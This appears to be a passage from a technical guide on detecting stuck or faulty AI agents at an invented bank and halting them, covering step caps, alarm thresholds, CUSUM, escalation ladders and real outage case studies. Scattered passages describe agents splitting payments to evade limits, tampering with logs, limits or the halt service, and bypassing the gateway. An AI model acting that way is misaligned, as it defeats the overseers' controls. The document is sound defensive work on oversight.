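The progress measure works here because each agent has its own objective. Suppose instead that invoice 3310 were one of 1,500 items in a single job, and the agent retried it after each successful match. Every match would reset the count, so the useless searches could continue all night. Each invoice should therefore have its own identifier and count within the job.

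### A combined rule

The detectors that need little computation are still useful alongside the progress measure because they can trip sooner. The rule below combines them, using invented thresholds. "Idle" is the number of calls since the last progress, and putting an objective on hold makes the gateway refuse all further calls towards that objective.

```
Before each call on objective G:
    if G is closed or on hold:
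        refuse the call and stop here
    if the business record shows new progress on G:
        set idle = 0, repeats = 0, warned_at = none

    if the call starts a new payment and an earlier
       payment on G is unconfirmed:
        put G on hold until the outcome is known
    else if total >= the cap for this type of objective:
        put G on hold for a person
    else if warned_at is set and idle >= warned_at + 3:
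        put G on hold for a person
    else if warned_at = none and (idle >= 10 or repeats >= 3):
        refuse the call, warn the agent, set warned_at = idle
    else:
        pass the call, add 1 to total and 1 to idle

After each result:
    if the same call gave the same result
       within G's last 20 calls:
        add 1 to repeats
```

Under this rule, the agent looking for £5,000 makes ten searches, receives a warning, makes three more and then has to stop. An agent that keeps sending exactly the same search is warned after four. In the case of the lost payment confirmation, the supplier receives £5,000 instead of £50,000, because the second agent's payment puts the invoice on hold. The bank might add a similar limit for emails, so that a supplier receives no more than two about an invoice whose status has not changed.

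Several agents may work on one objective at once, so the gateway has to check and update these counts in one indivisible step, as it does for spending limits. It also needs to distinguish a lack of progress from a lack of data. If the accounts system stopped sending updates, every objective would look stuck within minutes, and the gateway would put hundreds of invoices on hold. If no objective has progressed for a few minutes, the gateway should raise one alert about the missing data and pause the payments until updates resume.

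### Is a step cap enough?

A step cap is enough for some agents. It takes a few lines of code, needs no connection to the accounts and guarantees that the agent stops, and most agent software already includes one. If an agent that summarises complaints normally makes ten calls, can only read files and has a cap of 30, the worst outcome is 20 wasted calls and a missing summary.

The cap is weaker where calls have effects. With a cap of 25, an agent could email a supplier 25 times before it had to stop. If the job then returned to the queue, the next agent could send 25 more. Attaching the cap to the objective prevents only the second batch. tianpan.co compares a step cap to a household fuse, which blows only after the overload. It also says that teams tend to double the cap when a difficult but legitimate job reaches it, so the next stuck agent can make twice as many calls.

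A cap in the software does not guarantee that a loop will stop, either. Hou and colleagues note that developers leave caps out, set them too high to matter or put them where they do not cover the loop. All 68 loops they confirmed lacked an effective limit, although the main agent frameworks provide one.

The invented bank should keep a cap on every objective as a last resort, because the progress data may fail or a definition of progress may be wrong. It needs the other detectors for agents that move money, change records or write to people outside the bank.

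### What to do with a stuck objective

The right response depends on the cause. Waiting suits a temporary failure or a request that needs an outside answer, such as a supplier's reply. The gateway or queue should enforce the wait, because an agent told to wait may ask again. Software that retries a failed call every minute makes 480 attempts in eight hours, but only eight if it doubles the gap each time, starting from one minute. The bank should cap the gap so that work resumes soon after the fault clears, and set a deadline after which a person takes over.

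Changing the method may help when the agent has misread an error or lost track of what it has done. The usual technique is to return a warning instead of a result, telling the agent that it has made the same call several times and should try another approach or report failure. In *RADAgent*, a warning ended 12 of 14 loops, and the other two ran until they reached the cap. All 14 loops were mild cases in which the agent mostly needed to be told to finish. Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to reflect when it was stuck, but its success rate stayed about the same (24.3%, compared with 25.1% without the prompt). Refusing repeated calls and returning the earlier result did not stop the model from proposing them.

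It is therefore reasonable to give an agent that is only reading one warning, with a firm stop soon afterwards. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes the same sequence, with a first warning and then a pause until the user approves. An agent that has repeated a payment should get no warning, because its next attempt could send more money. Any warning should name the approaches the bank permits, or the agent may try to bypass a control that was working properly.

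Handing the job to a person is the best response when the goal needs a judgement the agent cannot make. JPMorgan Chase advises firms to assess whether an agent can avoid repeated or compounding retries and can hand over to a person or another process. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent report what it completed, why it could not finish and what might help, and that the software save its state so work can resume. The gateway should add its own list of the calls made and any unconfirmed payments, since the agent's report may be wrong. Given the invoice, the failed searches and a payment of £4,985 from Hartley Ltd, a clerk would probably spot the £15 fee within a minute.

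The bank should close an objective when nobody should complete it, for instance because the supplier has withdrawn the invoice. It should first resolve any unconfirmed payment. The gateway then marks the identifier as closed and refuses every later call that carries it, including calls from helpers and from retries suspended in the queue. Only a person or a fixed rule should be able to close an objective, because an agent could otherwise dispose of difficult work by declaring it finished. If the invoice becomes valid again, a person can reopen the objective with its old count still visible.

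Sometimes many objectives get stuck at the same time. If fifty invoices go on hold within ten minutes, all with the same error from the payments interface, fifty clerks working separately would each find the same fault. The gateway should group the holds by error message and by the agents involved, and send the duty incident manager a single alert. The permanent fix for the two agents looping over tax numbers is to change their instructions. Otherwise, the next invoice from an exempt supplier will start the same loop.

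## Setting the triggers

When fifty invoices go on hold within ten minutes, the invented bank's duty incident manager receives a single alert and has to decide whether to stop anything else. The cause could be a short outage at the payments interface or a fault that is about to misdirect every payment. Setting triggers in advance lets the bank decide without pressure how much evidence each kind of stop needs.

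### Weighing a false halt against a missed fault

The basic rule is to halt when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Halting the agent is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *C* ÷ *L*, where *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *C* is the cost of halting, and *L* is the loss that a halt would avoid. The bank pays *C* whether or not the fault is real, because either way payments go out late and staff have to sort the unfinished jobs. If the bank carries on, it loses *L* with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *p* × *L*.

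Suppose a global halt costs the invented bank £200,000 in staff time, late-payment charges and lost business. Without the halt, the payment agents would send money to the wrong accounts for another five minutes, for a loss *L* of £6 million. The bank should halt if *p* is above about 3.3%. Stopping one agent might cost £500 and prevent one more minute of its payments, worth £30,000, so the bank should stop that agent if *p* is above about 1.7%.

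With thresholds this low, many justified halts will turn out to be false alarms. If the bank ordered 20 global halts, each on a 5% chance of a real fault, it would spend £4 million and on average prevent one £6 million loss.

The table shows how the threshold for a global halt moves when the inputs change.

| Situation | *L* | *C* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | £6 million | £200,000 | 3.3% |
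| Loss ten times larger | £60 million | £200,000 | 0.33% |
| Every payment at the £25,000 cap | £30 million | £200,000 | 0.67% |
| Bank recovers 60% of the money | £2.4 million | £200,000 | 8.3% |
| Halt would miss a major payment deadline | £6 million | £1 million | 16.7% |

For a single agent, a loss ten times larger would lower the threshold from 1.7% to 0.17%.

All three inputs are hard to estimate. The bank can estimate *C* from past outages, but not the harm to a supplier that misses its own payroll. *L* depends on how long the fault would last if nobody ordered a halt. *p* is the hardest to estimate because serious faults are rare, and a bank that has run agents for a year may never have had one. If *L* and *C* could each be three times too high or too low, the 3.3% threshold could be anywhere from 0.4% to 30%. The rule is still useful because it shows that a large possible loss justifies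 stopping on slight evidence. It also lets staff debate each input separately.

A quick check before halting can be worth making. Suppose a clerk can confirm within a minute whether the account numbers are right. Waiting costs another £1.2 million if the fault is real and saves £200,000 if it isn't, so checking first is cheaper when *p* is below about 14%. A five-minute check is cheaper only when *p* is below 3.2%, and in that range the bank would not halt anyway. Few investigations give a certain answer within a minute, so stopping before diagnosing is still the safer general rule.

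*p* and *L* also need separate controls. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a kill switch that trips when a model's confidence falls too low, a sign that *p* has risen. It also proposes a ceiling on the size of any one action, which limits *L*. The paper argues that neither control can replace the other, since a confident agent can still send £25,000 to the wrong account.

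### Fifty-eight false alarms a day

If the invented bank checks each of its 400 agents once a minute, it makes 576,000 checks a day. Even a detector that wrongly raises an alarm in only 1 of every 10,000 checks would produce about 58 false alarms a day. If each false alarm stopped a single agent, the stops would cost about £29,000 a day. If each triggered a global halt, the bank would stop all its agents every 25 minutes on average, at a cost of £11.5 million a day.

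Most alarms would be false even if the detector never missed a fault. Suppose one real fault occurs among the 400 agents every ten days. In that time the detector raises one true alarm and 576 false ones, so an alarm has a 0.17% chance of being real, a tenth of what the bank needs to justify stopping even one agent. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance would rise to about 1.7%, roughly the break-even point. A global trigger that made the same number of checks would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 210 million to cause only one false halt a year.

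Published test results can hide this problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that tests contain a far higher share of bad cases than real work does, so the proportion of correct alarms in a test is a poor guide to the proportion in use. It suggests limiting false alarms according to how many alarms people can review. Reviewing 58 alarms a day at ten minutes each would take nearly ten hours of staff time.

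According to the same paper, some detectors cannot reach a low false-alarm rate at any threshold. If a language model scores each payment's risk from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to one in every 1,000 healthy payments, the false-alarm rate cannot fall below one in 1,000, even when only a score of 10 triggers an alarm.

Language models used as monitors have much higher false-alarm rates. In *AgentForesight* (2026), a model trained specially for the task raised false alarms on 2.37% of healthy runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 43.2% and GPT-4.1 on 85.8%. If the invented bank treated each of its 20,000 daily invoices as a run, the specially trained model would raise 474 false alarms a day. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested newer models on samples that did not need an alert. GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly flagged between 22% and 88% of them, depending on the test, and GLM-5.3 between 12% and 36%. Routine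 invoices may be easier to judge, but a bank should measure such a monitor's false-alarm rate on the bank's own work before letting it stop agents.

A detector's false-alarm rate can be much higher per run than per call. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call that raised at least one flag in 59% of runs. If the flags had been independent, the figure would have been about 69%, but they tended to cluster in the same runs. A bank can use the rate per call to estimate reviewers' workload if each flag sends only one call for review. If a flag stops the agent, the bank needs the rate per run and a stricter threshold.

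A bank that cannot estimate the cost of a false halt can instead limit the number of false halts, say to two a day, and choose the threshold that catches the most faults within that limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes both approaches and warns that an overall limit does not limit false halts within each group of agents. Two false halts a day among 400 agents may be tolerable, but not if both always affect the payment agents at month-end.

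### Waiting for more evidence

A bank can reduce false stops by stopping an agent only when two checks in a row raise an alarm. If false alarms were independent, this would cut the invented bank's false stops from 58 a day to about one every six months. But they are seldom independent, because an unusual invoice that triggers a false alarm at 10:00 may still be there at 10:01. If one in ten false alarms repeated, the bank would still have about six false stops a day. Waiting the extra minute would also let a faulty agent send out another £30,000. Alarms from two different sources, such as the gateway and the payments system, are stronger evidence than two alarms from the same source.

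The bank can also add up evidence over a window of time. Suppose the forty payment agents together normally make two payments a minute to accounts the bank has never paid before. A brief burst would not reach a limit of 60 such payments in any ten minutes, but a sustained rise would. The disadvantage is that a new fault takes longer to detect, because the window still includes normal minutes from before it began.

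A running-sum test, usually called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), avoids choosing a window. Each minute, the software updates a total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the latest count and *k* is an allowance somewhat above the normal level. The alarm sounds when the total *S* reaches a threshold *h*. Because *S* cannot fall below zero, low counts in the morning do not offset high counts in the afternoon, which could hide a fault.

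With an allowance of 4 and a threshold of 20, the total stays at zero in a normal minute, when two payments go to new accounts. If a fault raises the count to nine, the total grows by five a minute and the alarm sounds after four minutes. By then, 28 more payments than usual, worth £140,000, have gone to new accounts. The table shows how long three tests would take to catch faults of different sizes.

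| Payments to new accounts each minute | Limit of 15 in one minute | Limit of 60 in ten minutes | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 9 | Never | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 6 | Never | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5 | Never | Never | 20 minutes |

Raising the threshold *h* reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on networks of agents, reports that the delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold. False alarms become rarer much faster. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a rule for a version of CUSUM that scores each observation by the logarithm of how much more likely it is in a faulty period than in a normal one. Under this rule, setting *h* to the natural logarithm of γ gives an average of γ checks between false alarms.

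Limiting false alarms to one a year for a single agent checked every minute requires a threshold of about 13.2. Limiting them to one a year across all 400 of the bank's agents requires a threshold of about 19.2 for each agent. The higher threshold makes false alarms 400 times less frequent but the delay about 45% longer.

The formula assumes the bank knows what normal and faulty work look like. A language model's output also depends on what came before it, so *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing for changes relative to recent history. If payments to new accounts normally rise to six a minute at month-end, the test above would raise a false alarm within ten minutes unless the bank used a separate allowance for those days.

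Statisticians have proved that when false alarms are very rare, CUSUM's delay is close to the shortest possible for a given false-alarm rate. Practical versions can be much slower. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used one to detect where a model's text becomes false. It took 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with a theoretical minimum of about 1.3 and 31 for a simpler detector.

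CUSUM also misses many agent failures. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 361 computer tasks. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, CUSUM caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. With a budget of 20%, it caught 56%. The statistical guarantee covers only false alarms, so the bank cannot treat the absence of an alarm as proof that an agent is working properly.

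### Automatic and human triggers

Automatic triggers act faster than people but respond only to what the bank already measures. A person can act on other information, such as a supplier's phone call, but may not know what counts as an emergency. Meghji told American Banker that most institutions using AI have not defined abnormal behaviour, so nobody would use the emergency stop until the damage was done.

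The bank should therefore do the expected-loss calculation in advance and give staff conditions they can observe. For the forty payment agents, one condition might be that two suppliers report money going to the wrong account within an hour, and another that payments to new accounts have tripled and nobody can explain why within two minutes. A duty manager at 3 a.m. can apply these conditions without estimating a probability.

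Alarms also need to be few enough that people take each one seriously. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated reviewers who tire as their workload grows. Sending them more decisions could make the simulated system less safe, and the safest policy sent them only some of the risky actions. This result is consistent with the trials in which real people approved more dangerous commands as a session went on.

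A sensible division is to let software make the stops that cause little disruption and have a person judge the more disruptive ones. For a possible global halt, the gateway could alert the duty incident manager and halt automatically if nobody cancels within 60 seconds. As with the clerk's check, the delay makes sense only when *p* is below about 14% and the manager can find the cause within those 60 seconds. When the evidence is stronger, the gateway should halt first and then alert the manager.

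### A ladder of responses

If the invented bank had only a global halt, it would have to choose between stopping 400 agents and doing nothing. Meghji also recommends graduated controls, because taking AI offline in the middle of payments without a fallback is itself an operational incident. The table gives one possible set for the invented bank.

| Step | What the gateway does | Evidence that might justify it |
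|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Halves the agent's payment rate | A running sum reaches half its threshold |
| Restrict to reading | Refuses any call that would send something or change a record | One unexplained alarm about a high-ranking tool |
| Require approval | Allows such calls again if a person confirms each one | The alarm continues and a reviewer is available |
| Stop the agent | Refuses all its calls and holds its jobs | A spending breaker trips, or two different sources agree |
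| Stop the group | Does the same for a whole business line | Several agents in the line show the same fault |
| Stop all | Orders a global halt | Unrelated groups fail together, or the controls themselves have failed |

Restricting an agent to read-only access comes before requiring approval because the gateway can restrict access immediately, while approval has to wait for a reviewer. The bank can take inexpensive steps on weak evidence. Suppose halving one agent's speed costs £50 and, if the fault is real, prevents £15,000 of wrong payments in the next minute. The step is then worth taking if the chance of a real fault is above about 0.33%.

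Moving up the ladder one step at a time is dangerous because it takes time. Suppose the supplier directory is corrupt but the bank notices the problem in only one agent's payments. If staff spend a minute on each of the first four steps, the other 39 agents send out about £4.7 million before the bank stops the group.

Some evidence should take the bank straight to a global halt:

- The payments system shows an agent's payment that has no matching record at the gateway, so at least one agent has found another route.
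- An agent has changed a log, a limit or the halt service, or has tried to.
- Agents in unrelated groups fail in the same way, which suggests a fault in a model, instruction or data source they share.
- Agents are passing a suspect instruction to one another.

In the first two cases, the lower steps may not work, because they depend on the gateway and its records. In the other two, the fault has probably spread beyond any one group.

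Several alarms that go off at once can all be false. With 58 independent false alarms a day, three would fall within the same five-minute period about once every three days. With six a day, that would happen about once in seven years, so cutting false alarms roughly tenfold makes the coincidence nearly a thousand times rarer. But a broken data feed can trip many breakers together, so the bank should check that the alarms rely on different sources before treating them as separate evidence.

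### What stock-market halts show about badly set triggers

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5% move in the main share index suspended trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the breaker's first day in use, trading stopped at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed for the day at 1:33 p.m., according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* DW reported that on 7 January the index reached the 7% level one minute after trading resumed from the first halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that night.

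Investors and analysts said the two trigger levels of China's stock market circuit breaker were too low and too close together, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). The regulator said the breaker was not the main cause of the market's fall but had done more harm than good. A test on past prices would have exposed the problem. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a review from the Bank of Finland's research institute, calculated that the breaker would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. A bank can run a proposed trigger on last year's payment records and count how often it would have tripped.

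US exchanges have both raised and lowered their trigger levels since 1988. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges with advice from trading firms, gives the history. The first levels were fixed numbers of points on the Dow Jones index, equal to falls of 12% and 19%. By January 1997, exchanges had set them at 350 and 550 points, or about 5.4% and 8.5%. Prices then rose, so by the first halt that October, 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%. The index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The market reopened after half an hour, soon reached the second level and closed for the day.

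The invented bank's limit of £100,000 a minute could become too tight in the same way. If the average invoice rose by a fifth, ordinary payments would come closer to the limit even though nothing was wrong. The bank should review such limits whenever the volume or size of its payments changes.

After 1997, the exchanges raised the levels to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the flash crash of May 2010, the market fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without tripping the breaker. The exchanges then lowered the levels to 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, 7% falls halted trading four times in ten days, including three times within six minutes of the market's opening.

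The Working Group concluded that the 2020 halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. All the shares in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of each halt's end. The Working Group's members had helped run or design the system, so they were not neutral judges. A more independent study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that price swings and trading costs rose just after reopening, but so did purchases of the hardest-hit shares. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that he saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before the halts, and that it would probably have been fine without them.

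### Whether a nearby threshold speeds the rush towards it

Chen's doubts come from research on the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it, which brings it closer. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model in which a halt prevents investors from adjusting their holdings when news arrives. In the model, investors become less willing to hold shares as prices near the threshold, so prices fall further and volatility rises. Data on US share-index futures from 2013 to 2020 broadly matched the model. However, large falls are usually volatile with or without a breaker, so the effect of the threshold is hard to isolate.

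Other evidence points against a magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the 2020 halts. The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, reasoning that the index fell past 7% on all four days and never reached 13%. That argument is weaker for the 7% level, since price moves after the halt don't show whether traders rushed to trade before it. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the research on circuit breakers as largely mixed.

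What a trigger measures may matter as much as the level at which it is set. Chen recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* found, in a mathematical model, that a halt triggered by volatility weakened the magnet effect. The equivalent for a bank is to measure payments that do not match an invoice as well as the total amount paid.

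The comparison with agents is limited because the magnet effect requires traders who know where the threshold is and fear being unable to trade. A payment agent that has not been told about a limit has no reason to make payments sooner as it approaches that limit. The people working with it might still do so, for example if a manager releases urgent payments early because a halt seems likely. An agent can also learn of a limit from a warning or a refusal, and then split its payments to stay below the limit.

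Market halts also serve a different purpose from agent halts. A falling share price may be correct, and a pause gives traders time to work out what the shares are worth, whereas a bank can check whether a payment was wrong by comparing it with the invoice. Stock markets reopen after a set time even if nobody has found the cause of the fall. Restarting agents that way would be unsafe if their supplier directory were still corrupt.

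### Halts that an attacker causes

An attacker who cannot log in to the halt service may still be able to trip a breaker. Suppose the example bank stops its payment line whenever fifty invoices go on hold within ten minutes. An attacker could stop all forty agents with little effort by submitting fifty defective invoices through the supplier website. The attacker might want to disrupt the bank or distract staff from a theft elsewhere. Repeated false halts might also persuade the bank to raise its thresholds.

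The best protection is a measurement that outsiders cannot easily change. The MWCB Working Group considered basing US halts on a single traded fund or futures contract, but kept the S&P 500 index. A temporary imbalance of orders can move the price of one product and cause a mistaken halt, while an index of 500 shares is harder to distort. The invented bank could count only invoices from suppliers it has paid before, and limit how much any one supplier can add to the count. When the defective invoices all come from one source, the gateway should block that source before it stops the agents.

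The bank should also keep its thresholds out of the agents' instructions. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends withholding details of monitoring from agents so that they cannot plan around it. An agent can still discover a threshold by trying different amounts, so the bank still needs its daily spending limit.

### Many firms halting at once

Banks that rent the same model could all see the same fault, or the same false alarm, the morning after an update. If they all halted, a supplier to several of them might receive no payments that day. Each bank's estimate of *C* would leave out much of this harm. A bank's halt may also cost more than usual because other firms would need the same outside staff and services to keep working.

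A coordinated halt takes a lot of preparation, as the stock market halts of March 2020 show. The New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges before each halt. CME, the main US futures exchange, did not receive the automatic signal and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

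If another bank that uses the same model orders a halt, the invented bank should raise its estimate of *p*, the probability that it has a real fault of its own. The estimate might rise from 2%, which is too low for a global halt, to 5%, which is high enough. But if every bank halts because the others have, one false alarm could cause dozens of halts. The invented bank should therefore restrict its payment agents to read-only access and ask the other bank what it saw. The banks need to exchange contact details in advance so they can reach each other at night.

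### Recalibrating after a change

A threshold is based on one agent's normal behaviour, so changing the model the agent runs on can make it useless. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) calibrated a CUSUM-based monitor for agents running one small open model and then applied it to agents running another. The monitor did no better than chance at telling failed runs from healthy ones, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After recalibration, it distinguished the two well. The calculation took seconds but required healthy runs from the new model.

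A bank should repeat the calibration whenever it changes an agent's model, instructions or tools, or the way the software summarises earlier work. These changes may also alter how the agent uses its permissions, so the bank should recheck its estimates of *L* and *C*. Its contract with the model's supplier should require notice of new versions and let the bank keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

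Before the new threshold goes live, the detector can run in the background, recording alarms without stopping anything. As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. To support a claimed rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, the invented bank would need 30,000 healthy invoices without a false alarm. That is a day and a half of work, but the test should also include a month-end. Staff need to check a sample of the invoices by hand, because a detector calibrated on payments that already contain an undetected error will treat the error as normal.

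During the test, the bank can hold the new model to lower spending limits, which work the same way with any model. Exact checks may also keep working when the model changes. Dubey tested software that recalculated each agent's stated total from the tool results and checked whether the agent had made every required call. Without calibration, the software raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, though by the same rule of thumb the true false-alarm rate could be almost 5%. It caught 96% of the failures, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. Such checks cannot catch a wrong account number if the tool itself supplied it.

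Staff may also need to loosen a threshold temporarily, for example when the bank takes over another firm's suppliers and payments to new accounts jump. The gateway should store an end date with every temporary change and restore the old value automatically. Otherwise, the looser threshold may stay in place for years, as one did at Citigroup after March 2020.

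## Running through a halt, restarting and rehearsing

The invented bank's estimate of £200,000 for a global halt assumes that the agents' work can continue by other means. If it can't, the halt will cost far more. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, argue that a kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers won't use it because critical work would stop. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, the software company that surveyed the 230 bankers.

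### When a halt is itself an incident

Suppose thirty of the invented bank's other agents screen customers' outgoing payments for fraud. Customers make 12,000 payments an hour, and each payment needs an agent's score before the bank sends it. A global halt would stop the scoring, so the bank would have to either hold every payment or release them all unchecked.

Holding the payments affects 12,000 an hour, and some customers may be due to complete a house purchase that afternoon. If the agents normally catch six frauds an hour, averaging £3,000 each, releasing the payments unchecked would cost about £18,000 an hour in fraud losses. Releasing them looks cheaper only until criminals find out that payments are leaving unchecked. They will then send as many fraudulent payments as they can.

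A bank can't skip sanctions checks during a halt, because UK and US authorities can penalise it for paying a sanctioned person even if it didn't know who it was paying. But ordinary software can match names against the sanctions lists, leaving agents only to clear the false matches. A bank that works this way can still send payments with no match and hold only the possible matches until the halt ends.

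During a halt to a fraud agent, fixed rules could release small payments and payments to people the customer has paid before, and hold the rest for staff to review. If the rules held 5% of payments, staff would have 600 an hour to review. The bank has to build these rules into its payment software beforehand, because nobody can write and test them during a halt.

The bank may also have to report a long halt as an incident. DORA requires firms to report major failures of their computer systems, even if the firm switched the system off deliberately.

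### Fallbacks and how long they last

The table shows possible fallbacks for four services, with invented capacities.

| Service | Fallback | Capacity | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payments | Clerks send urgent payments and the rest wait | 20 clerks send 200 an hour, or 1,600 of the day's 20,000 | A day or two, until ordinary invoices become overdue |
| Fraud screening | Fixed rules release low-risk payments and hold the rest for staff | The rules can handle every payment; 30 reviewers can check 450 held payments an hour | About 12 hours, if no customer should wait more than four |
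| Lending | Loan officers use the older scoring method | 40 officers decide 240 applications a day, compared with a normal 1,000 | A week for most applicants, a day for those with a purchase deadline |
| Customer service | Staff answer urgent calls; a web form collects the rest | 50 staff take 400 calls an hour, compared with a normal 2,000 | A few hours, with a separate line for lost cards and suspected fraud |

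The invented bank's fraud rules may miss newer kinds of fraud if it wrote them before it had agents and then stopped maintaining them. The bank can run the rules in the background every day and compare their decisions with the agents'.

A fallback may also fail for the same reason as the agents. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a faulty change to a shared safety filter disrupted all the Gemini models on its Vertex AI service for almost two hours on 27 February 2026. A bank that planned to replace one Gemini model with another could have lost both. An outside service may also share the agents' dependencies. Persona's *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) records how an identity-verification service went down with its cloud supplier. A lender with agents on the same cloud could not have used that service as a fallback.

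The people who check the agents' work are the obvious candidates to do it by hand during a halt. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. A bank has a strong incentive to reduce that cost, but doing so may also cut the staff it would need during a halt. Those who remain can lose the skill if they only approve what an agent has prepared, so each of them should process some cases by hand every month.

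A bank should settle these questions before it buys an agent. Under Singapore's new guidelines on AI risk, published on 7 October 2026, firms should consider contingency plans for unexpected behaviour before they adopt another company's AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

### Staffing a fraud backlog

During a halt, the backlog of held payments grows according to

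backlog = (*a* − *s* × *r*) × *t*

where *a* is the number of payments arriving for review each hour, *s* the number of reviewers, *r* the number each can check in an hour and *t* the length of the halt in hours. The formula applies when payments arrive faster than staff can check them.

In the invented bank, 600 payments an hour need review. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each can check 15 an hour, so thirty reviewers check 450 and the backlog grows by 150 an hour. After the agents return, only 60 payments an hour need a person, so the reviewers can work through the backlog.

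| Reviewers | Backlog after a six-hour halt | Wait for the last payment held | Time to clear the backlog after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,800 | 6 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 30 | 900 | 2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 40 | None | A few minutes | None |

With twenty reviewers instead of thirty, the backlog doubles and takes more than three times as long to clear. If the bank wants no customer to wait more than four hours, the halt can last 12 hours with thirty reviewers but only four hours with twenty. A 12-hour halt also needs a second shift of reviewers.

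If the bank loosened its rules to hold 450 payments an hour instead of 600, thirty reviewers could keep up, but more fraud would get through. Payments also arrive unevenly, so the bank should plan for its busiest hour.

### Google Cloud: an emergency switch that took 40 minutes

On 12 June 2025, a failure at Google Cloud disrupted services around the world. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The failure began in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request is within the customer's permissions and usage limits.

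On 29 May, Google had added code to Service Control, along with a "red button" that could turn the new code off. Engineers released the code one region at a time, but nothing during the release caused it to run. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change containing blank fields spread to every region within seconds. The new code ran for the first time, could not handle the blanks and crashed Service Control everywhere.

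Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and reached every region within 40. If the invented bank's halt took 40 minutes, the payment agents could send out £48 million. The bank's halt flag avoids part of this delay because the gateway already reads it on every call, so the duty officer doesn't need to install anything before using it.

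The restart caused a second problem in some of the larger regions, where many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they relied on. Google had not given them random delays between attempts. In the worst-affected region, us-central1, engineers had to limit how quickly copies restarted and send some traffic to other databases. Recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. According to an earlier notice from Google (2025), the whole outage lasted three hours, and several products had backlogs for up to an hour afterwards.

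The invented bank could do the same to its own identity system if all 400 agents restarted in the same second and asked for new credentials. The bank should restart them at random times over several minutes and add a random amount to each retry delay. Doubling the delay after each failure isn't enough, because agents that failed together would also retry together.

The outage disabled Google's status page too, so its first public notice came about an hour late. *Incident Review*, from the software company GitLab, records attempts to reach Google's support before the notice appeared. A bank needs a way to reach its staff and customers that doesn't depend on the systems it may have to halt.

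### Cloudflare: a killswitch that caused an outage

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, caused an outage by using a killswitch that takes effect within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. An internal testing tool didn't support the change, so they used the killswitch to turn off the tool's rules.

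Cloudflare had used this killswitch several times before, and its staff followed the written procedure. But they had never used it on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The killswitch correctly skipped that set, but later code tried to read the set's results and failed because there were none. The error had gone unnoticed in the code for many years.

The change reached the whole network within a minute of its release at 08:47. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and service returned a minute later. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

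A halt at a bank could fail in the same way. If a payments program expects a fraud score with every payment, it might crash when a halted agent sends none. The bank should test every program that uses an agent's reply to see what it does when the reply never comes.

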